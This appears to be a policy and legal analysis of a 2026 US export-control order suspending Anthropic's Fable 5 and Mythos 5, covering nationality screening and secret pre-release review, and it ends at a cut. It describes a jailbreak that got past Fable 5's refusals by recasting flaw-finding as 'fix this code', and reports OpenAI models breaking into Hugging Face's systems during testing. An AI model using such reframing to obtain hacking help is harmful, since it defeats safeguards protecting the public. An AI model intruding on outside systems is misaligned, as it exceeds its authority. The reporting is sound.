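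Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed this process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. Their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. Kessler testified in July that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, but he was talking about other departments' approval of a letter, whereas § 4817 requires their involvement in choosing the technology beforehand. This authority does not support the order unless the government had already identified frontier models through that process.

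### The government's best replies

Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The argument is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if a jailbreak might give foreigners a hacking tool, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. That is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that there was an export to stop. Loveless thinks Anthropic accepted much the same premise. The company's public objections were about how serious a flaw should be before the government intervenes, and what procedure the government should follow.

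Commerce could defend the premise by pointing to distillation, which can copy some of a model's ability from its answers alone. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If export law exists to keep know-how from adversaries, it seems odd to control the file containing a model but not large numbers of answers that can transfer some of the same ability.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The possibility of extracting something valuable has therefore not been enough to create a release. This is a good answer for users in the United States but not for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For users abroad, Anthropic would have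 to rely on the 2014 opinion and the fact that the model has not moved.

Distillation also requires collecting a great many answers for that purpose. A single question about tax law reveals nothing useful for building a model. Even if a completed distillation counted as a release, that would give Commerce a reason to restrict bulk querying or suspicious customers, but not to cut off everyone else. The provider also might not be the violator. BIS reasoned in 2016 that when someone hacks into a database and takes controlled technology, the hacker causes the release and the "unwitting victim" is not responsible. That defence would be harder to use for a provider that knew of the copying and let it continue.

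Rozenshtein's suggestion is more promising for the government because it doesn't require a theory about the model. The EAR define technology as "information necessary" for the development or use of items they otherwise cover, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes instructions for building a controlled hacking tool and sends them to someone in Berlin, that information has left the country, whether or not the weights have. If the user is a foreigner in the United States, sending the instructions would be a written exchange of technology, which the regulations count as a release.

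This would control only particular answers. Help with French grammar is not necessary for developing anything on a control list, and an answer that only repeats published information falls outside the EAR too. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick controlled the models by name, without mentioning their answers or saying which controlled items the answers might help someone make. It also argues that answers the models haven't yet written are only "potential access". The second objection is weak, because every licence requirement concerns exports that haven't happened yet.

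To justify banning all of the model's answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein noted that this would turn the legal question into a factual one, and the two sides disagreed about the facts. Officials thought the jailbreak was serious, while Anthropic said it exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. A narrower order, such as one requiring Anthropic to block specified kinds of cyber assistance to unlicensed foreigners, would have been easier to defend. The safeguards on Fable 5 were supposed to do nearly the same for everyone.

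### Other legal routes

Commerce could have tried to put the models on its control list. The Diffusion Rule's category for closed weights, 4E091, was still in the printed regulations in April 2026, but the Trump administration was not enforcing it. BIS also has a series of temporary classifications, 0Y521, for items it has not yet permanently classified. With a listing, every developer would have known what the government wanted to control, but there would have been the same problem with ordinary users, because listing an item doesn't make every use of it an export.

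The government could avoid the question of what counts as an export by controlling what Americans do for foreign intelligence services. The Export Control Reform Act also covers activities by "U.S. persons" that are connected with foreign military intelligence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted when it wrote rules under that power in 2021. BIS had said in its 2009 opinion that similar limits on helping weapons programmes can apply to a service that is otherwise outside the EAR. The provider must know that its service will assist the forbidden activity, though awareness of a "high probability" counts as knowledge. This is a sound basis for ordering a company not to serve the GRU or its fronts, but it can't justify cutting off every foreigner, since a provider has no such knowledge about most of them.

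The US government usually restricts services through sanctions law. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions and dealings in property as well as exports. OFAC's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. In 2009, BIS warned that a cloud provider might need a Treasury licence even if it didn't need one from Commerce.

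Using that law here would create other problems. OFAC has no close equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The existing emergency order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, was designed for imports and calls for officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from the emergency powers act, through the Berman Amendment, to protect the exchange of ideas. It is uncertain whether a model's answers qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay describes OFAC's exception as covering material that already exists, but a model writes its answer only after someone asks for it.

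The essay calls the Berman Amendment a limit that the EAR lack. That is true of the regulations in general, but § 4817, one of the two authorities Lutnick cited, contains the same limit. The commerce secretary may not use that section to control anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which contains the exemption for informational materials.

### The Legion lawsuit

A customer brought these arguments to court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation technology, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). In *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act (MLex,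 *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also disputed that using a model over the internet releases the model, and invoked the exemption for informational materials.

Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It wanted its access restored during the case to prevent the destruction of its business.

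MLex calls Legion an American company, while Mealey's, in *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026), calls it Canadian. The difference could matter in court because a company incorporated in Canada is a foreign person, so the order covered it directly. An American company lost access only because Anthropic shut out everyone, and the government could have blamed Anthropic for that. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so it is not enough for Legion or any other challenger to argue that Commerce explained itself badly. The stronger argument is that Commerce lacked the power to issue the order.

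Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, a week after Legion sued, which left the judge with no order to vacate. Courts normally dismiss such a case as moot unless the plaintiff can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again. The end of the controls also gave both sides less reason to continue the suit. The press accounts of the suit all date from the two days after the filing.

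### Whether Congress will settle it

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. A court would give the vote limited weight, because one chamber's bill is not law and its supporters may have wanted only to remove doubt about whether existing law covered remote use.

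If the bill became law, it would remove the main objection to treating foreign customers' use of a model as an export. Commerce would still have to bring the model under control, by listing it or by sending another letter. Because the bill focuses on foreign access, it also applies less clearly to the French engineer in Ohio. BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule deals with the use of chips and doesn't settle whether answering a prompt exports a model.

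## Barring users by nationality: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic complied with the June order by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans, although the order applied only to foreigners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls eighteen days later, after Anthropic had improved a safeguard unrelated to nationality.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers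 to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

Accounts from Anthropic's side say that officials knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. Another told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

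That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, for her opinion of their paper, and she described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers told Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, to look for security flaws in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code with planted ones. Fable 5 declined. They got further by changing the request to "fix this code", and in several manual steps they turned the models' output into scripts that test the repairs. This approach gets around the refusal because a repair shows where the flaw was, and a good test of the repair tries the attack it should prevent. Anthropic gives a similar account and adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit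 a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House learned of the jailbreak almost by chance. Amazon had already told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about Fable 5 but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. This account comes from two unnamed sources, and Amazon won't discuss it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios heard that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night and the next morning.

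The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. Sacks gave the government's version on X, writing that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's sources don't really contradict him on that point. They say Amodei argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

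President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after five, and by about ten that evening users had lost access to both models.

### Why officials acted

Bloomberg saw a copy of Lutnick's letter and reported, in a story carried by News Times, that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters also saw a copy and reported that he noted a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. Both reports are probably right. Lutnick named the risk, as his chosen regulation requires, but apparently offered no evidence for it.

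Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before Congress in July. According to S&P Global, he said "It wasn't based on a phone call," but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a congresswoman asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler could still be right, since strong safeguards may leave a risk that officials won't accept. But in that case the government needed to say how much risk was too much, which it didn't do.

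Two other reasons come only from anonymous sources. Albergotti (2026) reported the first in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a single person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

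The suspicion is not implausible just because Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. Cody (2026) recalls in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the hackers had posed as a security firm doing authorised tests. Something similar could have happened with Mythos, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

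The second anonymous account concerns SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Earlier in the spring, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, the Washington Post reported. A WIRED story, republished by AI News as *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026), identified SK Telecom as the addition that alarmed officials. They alleged that the carrier had ties to China, and the White House asked Anthropic to cut it off. Anthropic did so immediately, and nobody threatened export controls at that stage.

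SK Telecom denies any ties to China. It had seven employees there and about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*. Its parent, SK Group, has far larger Chinese interests, including in semiconductors.

These accounts would explain why the order was so much broader than the flaw. Two White House officials told the Post that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Herrera and Nolan, also citing the Post, report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. A person close to the administration told WIRED that SK Telecom and the jailbreak together convinced the White House that it couldn't trust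 Anthropic with the technology. If so, the Amazon report triggered the order but wasn't the main reason for it.

Anthropic regarded the two matters as separate. A person close to the company told WIRED that Lutnick's letter doesn't mention the Korean carrier or China. This is hard to reconcile with Reuters's report, unless the letter refers to China only by citing a regulation that names it.

### How the controls ended

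Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan, and the controls were still in place.

Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, when he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because Commerce could review a list of the organisations using it, which it couldn't do for a product open to the public.

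On June 30 Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work with the testers. It also promised to warn promptly of serious jailbreaks and to supply computing power for joint research.

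None of this helps identify foreigners. Commerce had restricted who could use Fable 5, but it got a change in what the model would answer instead. On July 1, a user in Paris could sign in with the same account as on June 11.

### Why Anthropic could not pick out foreign users

Anthropic explained the total shutdown by saying that the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Lutnick had restricted foreign destinations as well as foreign people, so if using a model counts as receiving it, Anthropic also had to know each user's location, because only American citizens and permanent residents who were in the United States were permitted to use it.

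A provider can see the internet address from which a user connects, which usually indicates the user's country. Blocking foreign addresses would have dealt with most of the first condition, although some users could have evaded the block by routing their connections through a server in the United States.

But location doesn't show nationality. A French student living in Boston connects from an American IP address, and may well have an American phone number and pay with an American bank card. Her email address is even weaker evidence of her nationality. A provider could combine all these clues and still be unable to tell her from her American roommate.

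Identity documents are better evidence, though not all of them show citizenship. A driving licence generally doesn't, since states also issue licences to foreign residents. A passport does, and a green card shows permanent residence, but many Americans have no passport. The provider also has to check that the document is genuine and belongs to the person using the account, and someone else may use the account later.

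Screening by nationality is even harder because many users don't deal with Anthropic directly. The company also sells its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the platform may hold the contract. The customer is often another company, whose staff can come from anywhere regardless of where it is incorporated. If that company builds Fable 5 into a legal research tool, the users are its own customers, and there may be a reseller between them too. Anthropic could require every firm in the chain to screen its users, but the screening would be only as good as the least careful firm. An automated program that calls the model has no nationality, so somebody would have to trace the person behind it.

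Greenberg Traurig advised employers to consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users. To apply such controls, an American hospital with one shared account would have to sort its staff by citizenship, and an employer that does this carelessly can break American discrimination law.

Even a good nationality check would let many foreigners through. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 120 million foreign users. A check that wrongly admits 1% of them would let in 1.2 million people, and one that wrongly admits 0.1% would still let in 120,000. Civil penalties under the export rules generally don't depend on intent, so a provider could be penalized even if it tried to comply. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreigner only by cutting off access for everyone.

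### What stricter identity checks would achieve

Anthropic's problem was partly a lack of time. With several months' notice, it could have asked users for a passport or green card, compared the photograph with a live image, blocked foreign internet addresses and made business customers vouch for their staff. These checks would have deterred most foreigners. They would also have made it harder for someone banned for misuse to open another account, and given investigators a name to start from.

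Intelligence services would be overrepresented among the 1% who still got through, because they would try again after failing the check, while ordinary users would go elsewhere. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one working account (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A real provider would notice some of the repeated attempts, but an intelligence service could also avoid the check entirely by paying an American to open an account or stealing one that has already passed. Nationality screening is therefore less reliable against the military intelligence users Lutnick was worried about than against ordinary foreign users who fill in the form honestly.

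Anthropic could probably afford to check its users' nationality. At an assumed $2 per check, verifying 50 million American users would cost $100 million, and the company had recently raised $65 billion. The loss of privacy is a more serious obstacle. WIRED reported that Anthropic thought it would be hard to screen by nationality while protecting privacy. The company would be collecting identity papers from tens of millions of people whose private conversations it also stores, which would give thieves two reasons to target it.

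The check would also block some Americans by mistake. If it wrongly refused 1% of those same 50 million users, half a million people entitled to use the model would lose access. A stricter check would usually keep out more foreigners but also more Americans. Even if the check worked perfectly, the company would lose all its foreign customers for as long as the control lasted.

A more basic problem with the design is that even if Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, criminals with American citizenship would have kept access to a model that officials believed anyone could jailbreak. A nationality rule suits the worry about China but does very little about hacking in general, the subject of Amazon's report.

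### Whether GPT-5.5 made the order pointless

The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic objected from the first day that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic later reported that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit that had been demonstrated.

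The company that ran these tests had a stake in the results, but outside specialists came to similar conclusions. Moussouris thought the paper showed ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories also wrote that GPT-5.5 and Kimi could replicate the ability in question.

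An unnamed administration official replied in Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. Evidence supports this too, some of it from the order's critics. Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded more often, as Cody notes.

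Anthropic compared GPT-5.5 with what Amazon had extracted from Fable 5, while the official compared it with everything the underlying model, Mythos 5, could do. GPT-5.5 would have been a poor substitute if the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities. On the public evidence it didn't, so blocking Fable 5 withheld very little that a hacker couldn't get from an ordinary OpenAI account. The government's remaining justification is the fear that somebody would soon find a worse jailbreak. That fear was reasonable, but it was equally reasonable on June 9, when officials let the launch go ahead.

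Critics also suspected that the administration was singling out a company it disliked. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This fits the official's claim that the bar would apply to any model at Mythos's level.

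Cody concludes more broadly that controls on AI models are unfeasible because a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. But the June order interrupted a service without moving the model file.

### Jailbreaks as a trigger for controls

Anthropic never claimed that Fable 5 was immune to jailbreaks. Before the launch, testers including the US government and the UK institute spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and it suspected that no provider could currently prevent all narrower jailbreaks.

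If Anthropic is right about that, as many security experts believe, finding a jailbreak can't be enough to justify a ban, because officials could find one in any model they examined. Herrera and Nolan write that, according to press accounts from the week after the order, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Commerce eventually accepted much less, since the new classifier sometimes misses even the one technique it was built to stop.

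The useful thing to ask is how bad a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

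Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. It would probably also score low on the third, because it took so many manual steps. But it would score high on the last, since "fix this code" is one of the first things a programmer would think to type. Officials needn't accept a scale written by the companies it would apply to, but a published threshold would at least let developers know in advance which findings might lead to the loss of a product.

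Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the behaviour described in Amazon's report without making the model worse at defence, because defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. Anthropic's remedy partly supports her argument. The company blocked the technique, but programmers with innocent requests now trigger the classifier more often.

The order may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its warning helped take Anthropic's newest product off the market. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that laboratories might become less open with the government. That would weaken enforcement, because officials learned of this jailbreak from a company that chose to tell them.

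### Reactions, and the case for a short halt

Stamos's letter had just over 40 signatures on the Sunday after the order and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security chiefs and researchers from companies such as Adobe, Nvidia and Sophos. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that they called Anthropic's models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said Chinese models were only months behind. They asked the government to lift the order and assess such risks openly in future.

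Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders had lost than of how serious the jailbreak was. Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and the shutdown took Mythos 5 away from the people working through them.

Foreign politicians mostly talked about dependence on other countries' technology. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the shutdown that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". British MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export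 controls on Anthropic*, discusses these remarks alongside European and Canadian plans for more independence in AI. Those plans came out shortly before the order, which then gave their supporters an excellent example of the risks of dependence.

If foreign customers moved to other suppliers, each new American order would affect fewer people. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some purposes. He also thought no other country was yet close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to worry the administration.

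The officials' best defence is that they were being careful. By Friday afternoon they had a warning from a company with every financial reason to protect Anthropic, perhaps a suspicion that China already had access, and a chief executive who told them the problem was minor. A provider can restore a service in a day, but nobody can undo an attack on a bank. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," a senior White House official told Politico. This is a fairly persuasive case for taking Fable 5 offline while engineers studied the report, but a less persuasive one for an eighteen-day halt during which GPT-5.5 remained on sale.

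It also doesn't explain why the order targeted foreigners. By Sacks's account, officials first wanted Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it. They turned to export controls when Amodei refused, probably because Commerce had no ready power to recall a model from Americans. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written. A provider that already had nationality checks could comply with the same order by cutting off its foreign customers, and keep selling the model to everyone else in the United States.

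## Government testing and approved-user lists before release

Two weeks after barring foreigners from Anthropic's models, the administration asked OpenAI to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of organisations at first. This is easier for a provider to carry out, because recognising twenty invited customers takes far less work than finding the foreigners among millions of accounts. But the request has a weaker legal basis, because the government has no general power to keep a new model from Americans. Every step before a finished model's public release therefore depends on the company's consent, and on what the company expects to happen if it refuses.

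### The steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2 order sets out the formal process in a short text published by the White House.

The process starts when a developer asks whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. The test is a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. Developers don't have to ask, and the order contains no penalty for those that don't.

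The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order counts those days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The public therefore waits through both the review and the partners' early access, and the order doesn't limit how long that early access lasts. The order gives officials no right to see the model if the developer refuses.

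The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners. Their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. A separate provision on helping defenders mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so the drafters probably had organisations like these in mind. The order also has no rule for resolving disagreements if the company wants a partner that officials distrust. A company that doesn't want to collaborate can choose its own early users, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing.

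The company also decides when to release the model to everyone. Nothing in this part of the order "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The order's bar on licensing models is narrower than officials have made it sound. Officials can't use these provisions to license models, but they can still use another law. The order expressly preserves agencies' existing authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue officials for breaking the promise. Commerce didn't breach the order's wording when it acted against Anthropic ten days later.

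A company that refuses to cooperate therefore faces no consequence under the order, but it may face a serious one under export law. Just Security predicted that the courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. That is probably right about a formal system, but courts can rule only if someone sues, and a company that agrees to a request has very little to challenge.

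### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 was ready before the formal process was in place. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request to restrict the launch came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. According to an unnamed source, Lutnick wanted to ensure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

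OpenAI's own tests partly supported them. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. When tested on the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but it didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on the company's scale.

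The limited preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on whether the government approved them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch its next model* (2026), relying on The Information, describes officials approving customers one by one. Showing officials a list is close to asking their permission if the company won't go ahead while they object.

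OpenAI executives said at the time that the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to the University of Georgia's repost of *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. So no agency was exercising any identifiable power over GPT-5.6. But Tom's Hardware cited a source who said that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Fable 5 had been off the market for two weeks, so the threat was clear without being stated. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues at length that when the government has just punished a company for refusing, a programme is voluntary for its competitors in name only.

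OpenAI had its own reason to agree to the preview, which it called the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. But it also said openly that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people defending networks, among others. Commerce's testing centre ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

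A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light to release GPT 5.6. A White House official objected to that phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official was right about the law, but over the previous two weeks OpenAI had delayed the finished model at the government's request and released it once officials were satisfied.

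### Who chooses the trusted partners

The same disagreement returned later in July, when CNBC reported that the White House was now dictating who got early access. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, a new programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners received each model, and companies would need the government's approval before including any partner in a launch. The White House again denied approving releases.

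CNBC's report doesn't match the official purpose of Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. The law firm K&L Gates explained in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that Gold Eagle carries out a different part of the executive order and doesn't review models. CNBC's source may have been describing what officials did in practice, or may have confused two programmes that involve many of the same agencies and companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as highly sought after by American companies that wanted early access, but outsiders didn't know how the programme worked.

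Organisations that want access to restricted models still have no published criteria for getting it. About 100 had access by early August, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026). She called the list of approved users an industrial policy without accountability, because researchers, small firms and civil society groups have no standing to negotiate a place on it. A bank that gets a model with strong hacking abilities a month early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool. A competing bank left off the list doesn't get that head start and can't find out why it was excluded.

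The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries about a worse outcome. If the criteria are secret, it pointed out, a president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the example shows why the usual defence of an early-access list, that somebody has to go first, doesn't justify hiding how officials choose.

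### The unpublished August framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, but they didn't publish the framework. The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. The official conceded this in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but said the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

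On August 4 the White House showed the text to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies could not scan or photograph it. A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies meant to follow the framework were essentially relying on memory.

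The framework's known contents come from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open-weight models. It defines neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks". Various officials carry out the review, rather than a single office. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that submits a model gives up much of its own use of it for a month, which is a good reason to submit late or argue that the model isn't covered.

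Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, because testing a half-trained model with no safeguards reveals little about the product. But a late review misses whatever happens earlier. During internal testing in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of that activity came from a model OpenAI had not released. No review in the last month before launch would have caught it, and the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

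Secrecy also makes the framework hard to obey. A developer has to plan months ahead for a 30-day review, so it must know early whether its model will be covered. One person described the definition of a covered model to Axios as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably do know, since they commented on a draft and talk to officials regularly, but a smaller laboratory that wasn't consulted has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Some of these developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

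De Mooy's remedy has long been used in export control. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that triggered a licence requirement, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. It could likewise publish the kinds of automated hacking that trigger a review, while keeping the test questions classified. Developers would then know whether they were subject to review, and hackers would learn very little from the list.

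### British testers

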